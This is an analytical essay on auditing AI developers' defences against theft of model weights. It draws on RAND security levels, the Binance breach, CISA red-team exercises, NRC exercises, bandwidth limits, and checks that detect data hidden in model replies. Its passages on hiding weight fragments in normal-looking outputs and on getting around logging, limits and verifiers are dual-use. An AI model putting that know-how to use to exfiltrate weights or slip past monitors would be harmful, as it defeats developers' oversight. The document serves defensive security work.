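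| Date | What the attackers did | What stood in their way | Why the chain continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | Infected the computer of an engineer on the wallet team through a tampered developer tool | Binance detected the infection, replaced the computer and reset his credentials | They had already learned what he did and whom he worked with |
| September | Offered a second engineer a job at an invented company and sent him a coding test containing malware | The engineer's own caution | They held several interviews first, including a video call with a supposed chief executive |
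| 20 October | Took over the systems of two wallet developers | The separation between one employee's computer and another's | They used the second engineer's computer together with an internal AI tool |
| 29 October | Ran a malicious script against the service that authorises payments from Binance's wallets | The service's login controls | They had stolen valid credentials |

Binance's standard response to the June infection couldn't erase what the attackers had learned about who worked with whom. Staff found the malware, replaced the machine and changed the passwords, and an auditor reviewing the incident a month later would probably have closed the file. In an attack graph, such knowledge is a separate state, because attackers keep it after they lose access to the computer it came from. Storm-0558 may have gained similar knowledge by searching Microsoft's documents in 2021.

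According to Binance's early account, reported in *The Binance breach came through a laptop, not a smart contract* (Chowdhary, 2026), none of the private keys that control the wallets leaked, so an auditor would have been right to conclude that the keys were secret. The attackers didn't need to copy the keys because they could make the signing service use them.

With model weights, however, an attacker who takes over the normal interface can query the model but can't copy the weights if the interface is well designed. To do that, he would need to take over a program that legitimately copies or moves the weights, like the backup program in the fictional example. An auditor should therefore ask which programs can read the weights and who can change what those programs do.

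The controls RAND lists for SL3 might not have stopped the coding test. At SL3, a developer tracks all the software on its devices and blocks programs that are known to be problematic or that break its rules. A test written for one victim would not be on any list of known malware. At SL4, devices with access may run only applications that the developer has approved, which should have blocked the test. Yet the attack relied largely on deception and stolen logins, and its length of about five months is within the "several months" RAND allows for an OC3 operation. Apart from the FBI's attribution, little in the published account of the attack would rule out a well-organised criminal group.

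Makhana Mornings notes that the report does not establish that an AI planned or carried out the theft by itself. The more ordinary danger is that companies give internal tools access to many systems to make the tools useful. If such a tool can act on two systems that an auditor has counted as independent layers, whoever controls it may be able to defeat both.

### RAND's independent layers

RAND mainly counters attacks that chain several weaknesses by requiring independent security layers, with two at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. The number rises because more capable attackers have more unknown flaws (zero-days) to use, and RAND assumes that attackers at SL5 can produce them quickly.

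RAND also requires reviewers, including the outside team that attacks the system, to test each layer separately and to count the failure of any one layer as a failure of the system's security. Suppose an SL3 developer relies on an interface that prevents copying and on a separate barrier that stops large amounts of data from leaving the network. The reviewers assume that the barrier is gone and try to copy the weights through the interface. If they succeed, the developer fails, even though the barrier would have stopped a real thief.

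The rule makes sense because a developer with two layers has only one left after the first fails, and at SL3 RAND assumes that attackers may have unexpected access or abilities. It also prevents a developer from excusing each weakness by pointing to another control. For example, Microsoft could have excused an old consumer key by saying that it didn't work for organisations.

Under this rule, a system with more layers is more likely to fail its review. If each layer independently has a 10 per cent chance of failing its test, the chance that at least one fails is 19 per cent with two layers, 34 per cent with four and 57 per cent with eight. But a thief who has to get through every layer is less likely to succeed when there are more of them. A failed review therefore means that the developer should repair a layer, not that a theft was likely.

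### How a developer could show independence

RAND asks only for a belief that each layer would withstand an attack without the others. An auditor might reasonably ask whose belief this is and what supports it.

Testing the layers one at a time only partly shows whether they are independent. If the interface still resists attack after reviewers remove the barrier, it evidently doesn't depend on the barrier. But both might depend on the same login system. If reviewers never attack that system, each layer could pass its own test even though a thief with one administrator's password could switch off both.

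A developer can look for such links by listing the software, hardware, suppliers, passwords and administrators that each layer relies on. Anything listed under two layers could cause both to fail. At Microsoft, such a list might have drawn attention to the software that checked both consumer keys and organisations' keys. The developer could then give the reviewers control of each shared item in turn and see how many layers they can defeat.

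SL3 is supposed to stop insiders, but two layers of security offer little protection against an engineer who administers both. The developer would have to divide the work so that no one person, and ideally no one manager, could turn off every layer.

Some shared parts are hard to find. Two security products from rival companies could both contain OpenSSL, widely used software for securing internet connections, and their brochures might not mention it. RAND counted 21 high-severity flaws reported in OpenSSL over nine years. A list of dependencies, like an attack graph, will miss whatever the developer doesn't know about.

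A developer also cannot prove by counting failures that its layers of defense are independent. To show with 95 per cent confidence that four layers fail together less than once in 10,000 attacks, it would need about 30,000 realistic attacks without a joint failure, and a company might commission only a few a year. Any claim of "one in 10,000" therefore comes from multiplying the failure rates of the separate layers, which is valid only if the layers are independent, so the calculation cannot be used to prove that they are.

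An auditor can still report, for example, that reviewers looked for shared dependencies, found three, and confirmed that the developer had removed two. This is more informative than a tick beside "two independent security layers", and it shows where a common cause of failure might remain.

### Longer chains and the chance of detection

A long chain can also help the defender, because each step gives the attacker another opportunity to make a mistake. If each step has a 20 per cent chance of setting off an alarm that staff act on, an attacker who takes five steps has about a 67 per cent chance of triggering at least one. With ten steps, the chance is 89 per cent. Independent layers can therefore be valuable even when each eventually fails, provided that getting through them takes time and produces activity that the defender can detect.

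For example, the State Department had paid Microsoft for extra logging that recorded access to individual emails, and its security team had written rules for spotting unusual activity in that log. One rule, known as "Big Yellow Taxi", set off several alerts on 16 June 2023. The activity could have been normal, and the rule had produced false alarms before, but staff investigated and that same day contacted Microsoft, which had not noticed that anyone was using its stolen key.

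This success depended on money and skill, as well as on the attackers having to take several steps. Few of the other victims had bought the extra logging, and few organisations analysed that log in detail. An alarm is most useful on a step that every attack path must include, and this alert relied on such a step. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board, the US cybersecurity agency CISA recreated part of the attack and concluded that the intruders could not have avoided leaving entries in the log.

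A thief of model weights usually has to move a very large amount of data. The SL3 list includes automatic detection of unusual traffic, such as sudden increases in volume. RAND also suggests placing a fake copy of the weights on a poorly secured server that no employee has reason to use, so that anyone who opens it sets off an alert. Theft of research secrets gives defenders less to watch for. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that a brief conversation or a glance at a screen can convey some of these secrets.

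The optimistic calculation also assumes a fairly clumsy attacker. If a skilled team has only a 1 per cent chance of setting off an alarm at each step, the defender has about a 5 per cent chance of noticing an attack with five steps. RAND writes that most advanced, persistent attackers remain undiscovered for years. Alarms can also fail together, since an intruder who gains control of the logging system may be able to silence all of them.

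The steps of an attack can be so far apart in time that nobody connects them. Microsoft's investigators had trouble dating the start of the 2023 intrusion because the company normally kept the relevant logs for only 30 days. If the company's theory about the engineer is right, the chain had begun more than two years earlier. Binance detected its attackers in June but still lost the money in October. To stop a chain after an alarm, staff have to ask what the intruder could have learned and which colleague he might approach next.

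Attackers also need enough time to act. At Binance, the thieves emptied five wallets of one currency within four minutes, and the unauthorised withdrawals went on for nearly four hours, according to Radar Digital's *Binance details US$ 6.34 billion attack and fake interview* (2026). RAND's SL4 includes a measure that would slow a similar attack on weights by delaying changes to the weight interface's code, for example by 24 hours, so that several people can see them and object. The measure is aimed at an attacker who controls two employees' computers and uses them to propose and approve a malicious change overnight. SL3 has a weaker version, in which security staff review sensitive actions before anyone can carry them out. With either measure, an attacker with two stolen accounts would also have to get the change past the reviewers.

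## Testing with simulated attackers

A developer can find out whether its controls stop an attack chain by hiring a red team, a group of skilled people with permission to attack a system as a real adversary would. An auditor can show that two people approved every change to the code that guards the weights, but a red team can take over two engineers' accounts and see whether anyone notices.

### Scans, penetration tests and red teams

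A vulnerability scan is the cheapest way to look for weaknesses. A program checks computers for flaws on a list, such as a published fix that hasn't been installed, and a company can run it every night. RAND cites data from the security company Qualys, whose automated scans detected known flaws or other security issues at about 40 per cent of websites. But a scan doesn't combine the flaws it finds into an attack, and it misses any flaw that isn't on its list.

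In a penetration test, testers try to break into a particular system, usually over days or weeks, and report the weaknesses they exploited. If the developer asks for a test of the interface to the weights, the testers normally won't also try to get past the office reception.

In a red-team exercise, testers get a goal, such as copying the weights, and choose how to reach it. They can target whichever employee, building or program looks weakest. They usually try to stay hidden, so the exercise also tests whether staff notice an attack and stop it. The exercise produces an account of one or two attacks, not a full list of flaws, so a developer still needs the other tests.

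Suppose a developer wants to know whether an OC3 operation could steal its weights. Before the exercise begins, it has to settle five things with the testers:

- The objective. The testers shouldn't remove the real weights, because a copy on their own computers would be one more thing to steal. The developer could instead store a file of random numbers, as large as the weights and with the same protection, and ask them to take that.
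- The rules, including which methods are off limits, which few employees know about the exercise, and how to stop it if something breaks.
- The starting access. The testers might begin with nothing, with an ordinary employee's login, or with control of one computer inside the network. Testers call the last of these an "assumed breach".
- The time and money. To match RAND's definition of OC3, ten experienced professionals would need several months and up to $1 million.
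- What counts as success. The testers might have to read part of the file, move all of it out, or move it out before anyone notices.

The testers then research the developer, attack it and log what they do. Afterwards they compare their log with the defenders' records. The developer fixes the weaknesses they found, and ideally the testers try again.

Any of these choices can decide the result. For example, a rule against sending staff fake emails would limit social engineering, which RAND's experts gave the top score of 5 for OC3. A developer could deliberately get a flattering result by setting overly restrictive rules, even if it followed them honestly.

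Testers who start with access to the network don't spend two months getting onto a first laptop, so they can test more of what lies beyond it. But if they then reach the weights, the developer has learned little about whether an outsider could have got in.

### What RAND asks for at each level

RAND's testing requirements grow with each level. At SL1 the developer's own security team looks for flaws at least once a year. At SL2 an accredited outside organisation must review and penetration-test the system before anyone considers it secure, and the developer's security team sends staff fake phishing emails to see who falls for them.

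SL3 is much more demanding. The outside team must be able to simulate an attacker with the relevant abilities, and RAND suggests people with experience at places such as Project Zero, Google's group for finding zero-days. The developer gives the team substantial funding, the system's design and code, and employee credentials for testing insider threats. It also grants any other access the team requests, if that would let the team test a different part of the system. The team pays special attention to the interface to the weights and to how users log in to that interface. The developer's own staff carry out continuous penetration tests, and the physical security of the buildings is also tested.

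At SL4 the outside team also needs a proven record of dealing with capable foreign intelligence services. RAND adds two tests that assume an attacker is already inside. In one, a program inside the protected area that holds the weights keeps trying to copy itself and contact a computer on the internet. In the other, people start from the server that holds the weights and look for creative ways to get information out. At SL5 RAND adds a dedicated team that searches for new zero-days relevant to the system.

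The lists therefore require developers to gather evidence about outcomes, which policy documents and settings pages can't provide. But RAND mostly specifies what goes into a test, such as the team's skill and access. It sets no minimum length or budget for the SL3 exercise and doesn't specify how often the elite team should repeat its testing. Under the main criterion for passing, which applies to independent security layers, defeating any one layer counts as a failure of the system's security.

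An auditor could therefore mark "advanced red-teaming" as done even if the testers took the weights on the fourth day. To make the entry useful, the auditor should read the testers' report and record where they started, how far they got, whether anyone noticed, and what the developer has since fixed.

Regulators could make the same mistake. Mitch and colleagues outline three regimes for AI developers, and only the government-enforced one includes independent government penetration testing. The other two verify compliance through incident reports, regular vulnerability scans and periodic audits by outside assessors. A developer could pass verification under either of them without anyone having tried to steal its weights.

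### What CISA's red teams found

CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, runs red-team exercises at government bodies and companies that provide essential services, and publishes accounts of some of these exercises.

In 2022, CISA tested a large organisation with sites across the United States. OODA Loop's *CISA Releases Red Team Assessment on Critical Infrastructure* explains that the agency's testers work in two phases. They first try to enter the network and stay there unnoticed, and then try to set off a response. CISA (2023) said this organisation had "a mature cyber posture", but its staff did not detect the testers in either phase.

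The testers failed to reach two of the sensitive business systems they were targeting. Prompts for a second login step kept them out of one, which is evidence for a control that RAND requires from SL1 upwards. They had a workable plan for reaching the other but ran out of time. That failure mainly reflects the length of the exercise, and an attacker with another month might have succeeded. A summary that reported only that two systems were not reached would hide this difference.

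CISA runs some exercises for much longer. One began at a federal civilian agency in early 2023 and lasted about eight months. It was part of SILENTSHIELD, a programme that CISA (2024) describes as unannounced, long-term simulation of a state attacker. The testers gained control of the agency's whole domain, the system that manages its accounts and computers, and nobody detected them during the first phase. They then worked with the agency's staff on the weaknesses they had found. By RAND's measure, eight months is longer than a typical OC3 operation but shorter than the year RAND allows for an OC4 operation.

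Another exercise shows why an auditor shouldn't treat a past test as reassurance in itself, even if a checklist would count it in an organisation's favour. According to CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience*, a critical infrastructure organisation asked the agency to test its security. The testers got in through a web shell that an outside company had left behind after an earlier security assessment. A web shell is a small program that lets someone run commands on a web server remotely. The testers then compromised the domain and several sensitive systems.

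In August 2026 CISA published the results of two red-team exercises it had run at the same time. WaterISAC's *CISA's Red Team Advisory Puts a Water Utility Under the Microscope* (2026) reports that one was at a government services organisation and the other at a water utility, and that the testers used nearly identical methods at both. The testers gained full control of both organisations' domains and got into their cloud systems.

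The defenders, however, performed very differently. One organisation learned of the intrusion only when CISA told it afterwards (Paganini, 2026, *CISA Red Team Fully Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs*). Its security tools had raised alerts, but staff did not act on them, partly because of false alarms and poor communication between departments (Expert Insights, *CISA Red Team Reached Two Cloud Tenants Despite Very Different SOC Maturity*). The water utility isolated three compromised workstations within 10, 2 and 20 minutes. It caught the testers' first entry so quickly that CISA had to switch to an assumed breach to continue (GRC Report).

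The testers gained control of both organisations' networks, but the utility stopped their first attempt to get in, and they needed help to continue. Because model weights take time to copy, this difference could decide whether a theft succeeds. An auditor who recorded only "compromised" for both would leave out the most useful part of the result.

These exercises show that a competent team can take over a respectable organisation's network without anyone noticing, and that defenders facing the same methods can respond very differently. They do not provide a general success rate for attackers, because CISA chooses which accounts to publish and several of the organisations had asked for a test, perhaps because they were already worried. None of the published accounts is about a developer that had put in place all the controls on RAND's SL3 list.

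### Force-on-force exercises at nuclear sites

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has a more regular programme, with a defined attacker and published results. Nuclear sites have to withstand the attackers described in a "design-basis threat", which sets out their characteristics, equipment and tactics. This description serves the same purpose as RAND's operational capacity classes. The NRC sends a mock attacking force to test whether the guards can stop such an attack.

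The NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors* describes how these "force-on-force" inspections worked in 2025. Inspectors first walked round the site, studied the guards' positions, and used a model of the plant to talk through possible attacks. From this, they wrote attack scenarios aimed at the site's likely weaknesses, with help from serving members of US Special Operations Command. The mock attackers then tried to reach and "destroy" enough safety equipment to damage the reactor core or the spent fuel. Electronic equipment simulated bullets and explosives. A second set of guards protected the plant throughout the exercise.

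The NRC defines the possible results in advance. An exercise is marginal if the attackers "destroy" some but not all of the equipment they need to destroy, and ineffective if the guards fail to carry out their protective strategy effectively. It can also be indeterminate, for example if the guards won by using methods that contradicted their training. Such a win doesn't show that the approved strategy works, which is what the NRC is testing.

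In 2025 the NRC carried out 33 exercises in 18 inspections. Thirty were effective, one was marginal and two were ineffective. From 2018 to 2025, eight exercises were ineffective, with between zero and two each year.

The two ineffective exercises amount to about 6 per cent of the 2025 total. If each exercise were an independent trial with the same odds, the true rate across all sites could still be as high as 18 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. A single site normally hosts two exercises every three years, and if its guards win both, the attackers' chance of success there could still be as high as 78 per cent. The NRC therefore has much better evidence about the industry than about any one plant, and an auditor of a single AI developer has evidence as limited as the NRC's for one plant.

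All eight ineffective exercises led to "Green" findings, which the NRC defines as having very low safety or security significance. There may be good reasons for each grade, but outsiders can't check them because the details are secret. The grade alone does not show that the guards failed to protect the site effectively in a mock attack.

The exercises also differ from a real theft of weights. The guards know that they are in an exercise, whereas CISA can test without notice. Most of the exercises simulate sabotage, and only one inspection in 2025 took place at a fuel facility that must also guard against theft. Good results against armed attackers also don't show that a site's computers are secure. Cybersecurity inspections produced 41 of the 61 security findings at power plants in 2025, although nearly all the findings were minor.

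After the 2026–2028 inspection cycle, the NRC plans to observe a single exercise conducted by the plant's operator instead of conducting exercises itself. This will cost less and may encourage operators to look for their own weaknesses. But one win by the guards is weaker evidence than two, and the operator will have more influence over how hard the test is.

### Matching a test to a class of attacker

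A developer that reports a failed attack should also state what kind of attacker the test represented. Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating security products such as smart cards, offers one way to do this. Its evaluators score each attack by the "attack potential" it requires, adding points for the time it takes and for the attackers' expertise, knowledge of the product, opportunity to access it, and equipment.

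For example, an attack that takes one expert (6 points) a month (4), with public information (0), easy access (1) and ordinary equipment (0), scores 11. One that takes several experts (8) three months (10), with restricted design information (3), easy access (1) and specialised equipment (4), scores 26. If the lowest score of any attack that works is 11, the product resists only attackers with "basic" potential. If the lowest score is 26, it resists those with "high" potential.

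Four of RAND's criteria for operational capacity (skill, time, resources and starting access) resemble these factors, so a red team could describe its attack in similar terms. If the team reported that three people reached the weights in five weeks, starting from one employee's login, a reader would know roughly which class of attacker could do the same. If the attack failed, the score would measure how hard the team tried.

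The scheme suits a single product better than a whole company. It has no separate factor for bribing an employee, and adding the points can give very different attackers the same total. An amateur who needs more than six months scores 19 points, all of them for time. Several experts who need one day and the most closely held design information also score 19. A developer might need completely different defenses against these two attacks.

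### What five failed attacks show

If five OC3-style attacks on a developer all fail, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on the success rate of such attacks is still 1 − 0.05^(1/5), or about 45 per cent. The calculation is the same as for an auditor's clean sample of code changes, but the limit is much higher because there are only five trials.

The number of tests that a developer needs depends on the success rate it wants to rule out:

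| Attackers' success rate to rule out, at 95% confidence | Failed attacks needed, with no successes |
|---|---|
| 50% or more | 5 |
| 20% or more | 14 |
| 10% or more | 29 |
| 5% or more | 59 |
| 1% or more | 299 |

For SL3, the number of failed attacks needed depends on what "likely" means in RAND's definition. If it means more than half the time, five would be enough. If it means 95 per cent of the time, the developer would need 59. At up to $1 million each, 59 attacks could cost $59 million. At three months each, running them one after another would take almost 15 years, and by then the developer's models and the attackers it faces would have changed.

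Real tests are also not identical, because the system being tested changes. After each exercise, the developer fixes the weaknesses found, and its staff become more suspicious for a while. Between exercises, it also hires people, moves to new data centres and changes its software.

The tests are also not independent. A team that always begins with fake emails may fail five times because of one good email filter, while another team might get in on its first afternoon by phoning the help desk. In the worst case, five such tests provide no more evidence than one, and a single failed attack leaves open any success rate up to 95 per cent. A developer can learn more from the same number of tests by hiring different teams and giving them different starting points.

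For example, the automated SL4 program that keeps trying to contact the internet could fail to connect 10,000 times in a week. Those failures would be excellent evidence that the routes it tries are closed, and the program would quickly reveal a careless change to the firewall. But they would provide almost no evidence about routes its programmers didn't think of.

A successful attack is more informative than a failed one. Suppose a developer has either a strong system that defeats 95 per cent of OC3 operations or a weak one that defeats half, and an auditor doesn't know which. A failed attack is 1.9 times as likely against the strong system (95 per cent versus 50), so it shifts the odds slightly in the developer's favour. A successful attack is ten times as likely against the weak system (50 per cent versus 5). It would take four failed attacks to outweigh one success.

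Testers who succeed can also show the route they took. Until the developer closes that route, anyone else who finds it can probably use it too, so the developer can't easily claim that the system resists such attackers. A developer that blamed the result on bad luck would have to explain why the same attack would fail next time.

Some of the testers' successes are open to fair objections. If the testers started with an employee's login, they have shown that an insider could take the weights, but not that an outsider could. The result also describes the system as it was during the test. Once the developer has made repairs, the system needs a new test, since a repair may fail or create another vulnerability.

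### What testers can't imitate

Some of the methods that real attackers use are illegal, too slow or too expensive for an authorised test.

RAND's experts gave extortion a score of 4 for OC3, the same as bribery. RAND points out that even minor criminals can find out where someone lives and threaten him, and that attackers can also create grounds for blackmail. They might persuade an employee to copy one harmless-looking file, then tell him this was a serious offence and threaten to report him unless he continues. A red team can't threaten people's families to test this. It could offer a fake bribe, but an employee who turns down $1,000 from a stranger might still accept a larger sum from someone he trusts.

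Planting an employee can take years. A state may train agents long before it has chosen a target, and because many organisations look for similar qualities in applicants, it can place those agents wherever they fit. An outside team with a six-month contract to simulate an attack can't do this. It also needs permission to attack anyone other than its client, so a developer's suppliers may be off limits. Real attackers can start with a supplier, as they did in the breach of the retailer Target.

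State attackers can also draw on a stock of zero-days, which are unreported software flaws. RAND expects capable attackers to hold several in widely used software at a time. Finding one is expensive, but a state that has one can use it in another operation at little extra cost. Testers would normally report a valuable zero-day for the software's maker to fix, so they are unlikely to keep a comparable stock.

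When testers can't perform a step of an attack, they are usually given its result. At SL3, they receive an employee's credentials, as if they had bribed the employee. They could also be given control of a server, as if they had used a zero-day.

The chance of theft through a bribed employee is the chance that the bribe works multiplied by the chance that a cooperating employee can get the weights out. Testers can measure only the second, but this is still useful. If they find that a cooperating employee rarely succeeds, it matters much less how easy he would be to bribe. With a hypothetical 70 per cent chance that the bribe works, the overall chance of theft is 35 per cent if a cooperating employee succeeds half the time and 1.4 per cent if he succeeds one time in 50.

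It matters a great deal which employee's credentials the testers receive, though. Testing with a marketing employee's credentials doesn't simulate an attack by the engineer who administers the servers, and testing with one set of credentials doesn't simulate two employees working together. The developer should also tell the testers what a real insider would know, such as which alarms his colleagues ignore.

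Government testers could narrow the gap. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, recommend exercises in which American intelligence agencies test the security of AI infrastructure. The paper focuses on attackers who tamper with models, but many of the same machines also hold the weights. Mitch and colleagues suggest giving AI developers more access to government penetration testing even if the industry otherwise regulates itself. Government testers should know more about how states attack than most private companies do, but they may be unwilling to reveal their best methods when testing one.

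### Why "no known breach" is weak evidence

A developer can count only the intrusions it has discovered, so it cannot be sure that real attackers have never succeeded, even if they test its security every day.

The most capable attackers often stay hidden for years, and RAND adds that some states developed new kinds of attack years or even decades before others discovered them. Someone reviewing an organisation's record during those years would have found nothing wrong.

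A record with no known breaches is stronger evidence of security when the developer is more likely to notice a breach. Suppose that, before looking at the record, an auditor thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that someone broke in last year. If the developer would notice only one breach in five, a clean record lowers the auditor's estimate to about 26 per cent. If it would notice nine in ten, the estimate falls to about 4 per cent.

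In a red-team exercise, the testers know exactly what they did and when, so a developer can compare their log with its own alarms and see what it missed. The government organisation in CISA's 2026 exercises could truthfully have reported no known breach while the testers controlled its network. The same report from the water utility would deserve more trust, because its staff caught the testers' first entry and isolated a compromised workstation in two minutes. A state's best operators may be stealthier than CISA's testers, so even a developer that catches every red team should expect to miss some real spies.

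## Controls whose effect can be calculated or proved

For a few controls, an auditor can calculate or prove what the control prevents without guessing what attackers will try. The result holds for amateurs and states alike, as long as certain assumptions are true. By contrast, a developer who relies on testing would need 59 failed attacks to rule out a success rate of 5 per cent, and the next attacker might still try something new.

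The clearest example is a limit on how much data can leave the machines that hold the weights. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026), in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, give the reasoning: if only 10 GB leaves a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 GB from it, whatever method they used. The shortest possible time for a theft is therefore:

effective size of the weights ÷ permitted rate

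The effective size is the smallest amount of data that would give a thief a useful model. RAND advises developers to assume it is a tenth of the real size or less. A thief could copy each weight at lower precision, using 4 bits instead of 16, and the model would still work fairly well. Many models also consist of parts called experts, only some of which process each input, so a quarter of the weights might be enough to provide dangerous abilities. If both reductions applied in full, a 1 TB model would shrink to a sixteenth of its size, or about 63 GB.

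### RAND's figures for a 1 TB model

The table applies the formula to RAND's example limits, for a 1 TB model with an effective size of 100 GB.

| RAND's example | Most data that can leave in a year | Shortest time to copy 100 GB |
|---|---|---|
| SL3: 1 GB a month for each of 50 accounts, all colluding or hijacked | 600 GB | 2 months |
| SL3: the same quota, with one dishonest or hijacked account | 12 GB | More than 8 years |
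| SL3: less than 1% of the weights a year | 10 GB | 10 years |
| SL3: 400 KB an hour from one server | 3.5 GB | More than 28 years |
| SL4: 5% of the weights a year | 50 GB | 2 years |
| SL5: 50 GB a month from an isolated network | 600 GB | 2 months |

An auditor could tick "output limit" in every row, even though two of the SL3 examples differ by a factor of 60 in how much data they let out. Fifty dishonest researchers are unlikely, but an intruder who took over the system that manages their accounts could use all 50 quotas. The intruder would then need two months to extract the weights, and an OC3 operation can last several months. With only one account, it would take more than eight years.

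RAND equates 400 KB an hour with about 100 bits per second, but 400 KB an hour is about 100 bytes per second, which is eight times as much. An auditor should check which rate the developer's engineers used.

The SL4 limit gives two years, twice as long as an OC4 operation. The SL5 cap looks weaker, but it also covers discs, drives and paper, and several people have to review and approve anything that leaves. The cap is also a fixed amount, which for a 10 TB model would be 6 per cent of the weights a year, close to the SL4 figure.

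A slow theft gives defenders more time to notice it. If they have the same chance *p* of noticing it each day, a theft that takes *T* days goes unnoticed with probability (1 − *p*)^*T*. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) assumes a daily chance of 0.1 per cent. At that rate, a two-month theft would succeed about 94 per cent of the time, a two-year theft 48 per cent, and an eight-year theft 5 per cent. These percentages are much less certain than the times in the table because the daily chance is assumed rather than measured.

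Some developers already use such limits. In May 2025 Anthropic announced "preliminary" controls on the bandwidth leaving the environments that hold its weights, and its accompanying report lists them among its measures against non-state attackers. According to a passage reproduced by the website AI for Less Suffering, the company expected the limits to become low enough to make it very difficult to steal the weights before being detected. An outsider who knows only that the controls exist has no number to put into the formula.

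### What the calculation assumes

The times in the table are correct only if several other things are true of the developer's systems:

- The limit covers every route out. At SL3, RAND applies it to only some of the ways of working with the weights. At SL4 it covers all continuous connections to the outside world, but not a person who walks out with a drive.
- No copy of the weights sits outside the limit. A forgotten copy on an ordinary research server could leave in hours.
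- The attacker can't raise the limit. If software sets it, so can a dishonest administrator, or anyone with his password. SL4 therefore calls for hardware, such as cables with limited bandwidth.
- Nobody finds a better way to compress weights. Brown and colleagues shrank a small model about 16-fold with little loss of ability, and saw signs that larger models might shrink further, though they did not fully evaluate those. At a sixteenth of the original size, the SL4 limit gives 15 months instead of two years. At a hundredth, it gives about ten weeks.

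The number of authorised copies also matters. RAND lets a developer keep copies in several protected setups, and describes the SL4 limit as applying to a setup's connections. If a developer had 20 setups and allowed each one 5 per cent a year, an intruder who controlled all of them could take a different piece from each and get 1 TB a year in total. At that rate, stealing the effective weights would take about five weeks.

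Each assumption needs its own evidence, which a developer could set out in a security case (a structured argument that a system meets a stated security claim). Some of this evidence is easy to get. The SL4 limit works out at about 1,600 bytes per second, so an auditor can test it by sending data through the connection as fast as it will go and measuring the rate. Showing that no forgotten copy of the weights exists is much harder.

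### Limits on a popular service

A public AI service has to send out a lot of data in replies to its users. Brown and colleagues estimate that a typical user receives about ten pages of text, or 30 KB, a day. At that rate, the SL4 limit for a 1 TB model would allow one setup to serve about 4,600 people. This helps to explain why RAND's experts disagreed sharply about whether output limits would harm legitimate work.

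A service with a million such users would send out 30 GB a day. An intruder who could use all of that traffic could move 100 GB in less than four days. Images, voice and video would raise the permitted rate further. Smaller models are also harder to protect this way. For a 10 GB model, a yearly output limit of 5 per cent of the model's size would be enough for only about 46 users, and RAND warns that the approach may stop being tenable if much smaller models gain dangerous abilities.

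Developers can set stricter limits if they compress the replies, since text generally compresses much better than weights do. Rinberg and colleagues tested an extreme version, in which a small model outside the protected area drafts an answer and then sends a large model inside ten yes-or-no questions about it. Only the ten yes-or-no answers, ten bits in total, have to leave the protected area. On problems that the large model could solve and the small one had got wrong, these answers let the small model correct between 23 and 72 per cent of its errors on easier tests and between 7 and 38 per cent on harder ones.

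Much of that gain came from the small model checking its own work. On one set of school mathematics problems, it corrected 23 per cent of its errors with the large model's help and 19 per cent when it answered its own questions. A developer using this method would have a very tight limit, but its customers would often get worse answers than the large model could give.

### Checking replies for hidden data

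Another approach restricts what an intruder can hide in the model's replies without limiting their volume. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, consider an intruder who controls the server that runs the model. The intruder could send pieces of the weights to an accomplice by hiding them in replies that look normal.

The defence relies on the way language models write. For each position in a reply, the model calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software then picks one at random, using a number called a seed to generate the randomness. Anyone who runs the same model on the same prompt with the same seed should get almost the same reply, so a developer can check replies afterwards:

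1. A trusted system logs every prompt, reply and seed.
2. A separate verification server picks some of the logged replies at random and runs them through a trusted copy of the model. It already has the full text, so it can check every token in a single pass, which costs less than writing the reply again.
3. For each token, it estimates how likely an honest server would have been to pick it, and flags the unlikely ones.
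4. Security staff investigate the server, user or account behind the flags.

The verifier can't require an exact match, because chips round numbers slightly differently depending on their workload. In the researchers' experiments, this meant that more than one choice was possible for about 2 per cent of tokens.

An intruder who wants to avoid flags can use only tokens that the verifier would accept. He can't hide any data at a position where it would accept only one token, and he can hide at most one bit where it would accept two. A free choice among 100,000 tokens could carry almost 17 bits. Adding up the maximum for each position gives an upper limit on the hidden data, whatever code the intruder uses.

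Rinberg and colleagues tested the method on four open-weight models, using 500 prompts from real conversations. On the largest, which has 30 billion weights, it cut the data an intruder could hide to less than 0.5 per cent of the maximum, so a theft would take at least 200 times as long. In their example, an intruder could steal a 1 TB model through a service that sends out 1,000 GB a day in about a day without the method, but would need more than 200 days with it.

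That example assumes the thief needs the full terabyte. At RAND's effective size, which is a tenth of that, the theft would take 20 days instead of 200, well within the reach of an OC3 operation. The check works better alongside an output limit. If the 200-fold slowdown also applied to the service with a million text users, the theft would take about 22 months instead of less than four days.

The paper gives two different false-alarm rates. Its abstract puts the rate below 10⁻², or 1 per cent, while its list of contributions gives 10⁻² per cent, which is a hundred times lower. A developer would need to know which figure is right before deciding how many staff to assign to reviewing the flags.

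The guarantee also depends on parts of the system that an intruder might attack. The logs have to be complete, the verification server has to be uncompromised, and the intruder must not be able to choose the seeds or predict which replies the verifier will check. If 1 per cent of replies carry hidden data, a random sample of 460 has a 99 per cent chance of including at least one of them, but an intruder who can predict the sample might keep hidden data out of it entirely.

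Even if all of this holds, the method doesn't stop anyone from stealing a disk or reading secrets from a server's timing or power use. An intruder might also find prompts that leave more choices open than ordinary conversations do. The experiments did not cover a common way of speeding up models, in which a small model drafts tokens for a large one to accept or reject, and the researchers expect some versions of it to let more data through. The method also only detects theft, so somebody has to act on its flags, and Target's staff failed to act on the alerts they received.

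Rinberg and colleagues suggest that a theft lasting months or years may not matter much, because the model could lose its value before the thief has all of it. This argument is reasonable for commercial loss but less convincing for misuse, because a dangerous model remains dangerous as it ages.

### Confidential computing

Confidential computing protects weights even while a processor is working on them. It relies on a trusted execution environment, a part of the hardware that keeps its contents secret from the rest of the machine and from its administrators.

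The term "confidential computing" covers many different arrangements, and RAND sets three conditions for using it to protect weights. The trusted execution environment must resist physical attacks, which the versions for AI chips did not do in mid-2024. The key that encrypts the weights must be generated inside the environment and stay there. The environment may run only signed code audited in advance, and that code may output only the model's replies.

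A developer could use confidential computing and still fail any of these conditions. If it kept a spare copy of the key on an ordinary server, a thief could steal that copy along with the encrypted weights and decrypt them elsewhere. An auditor has to check where the key is, who can sign new code, and what that code can output.

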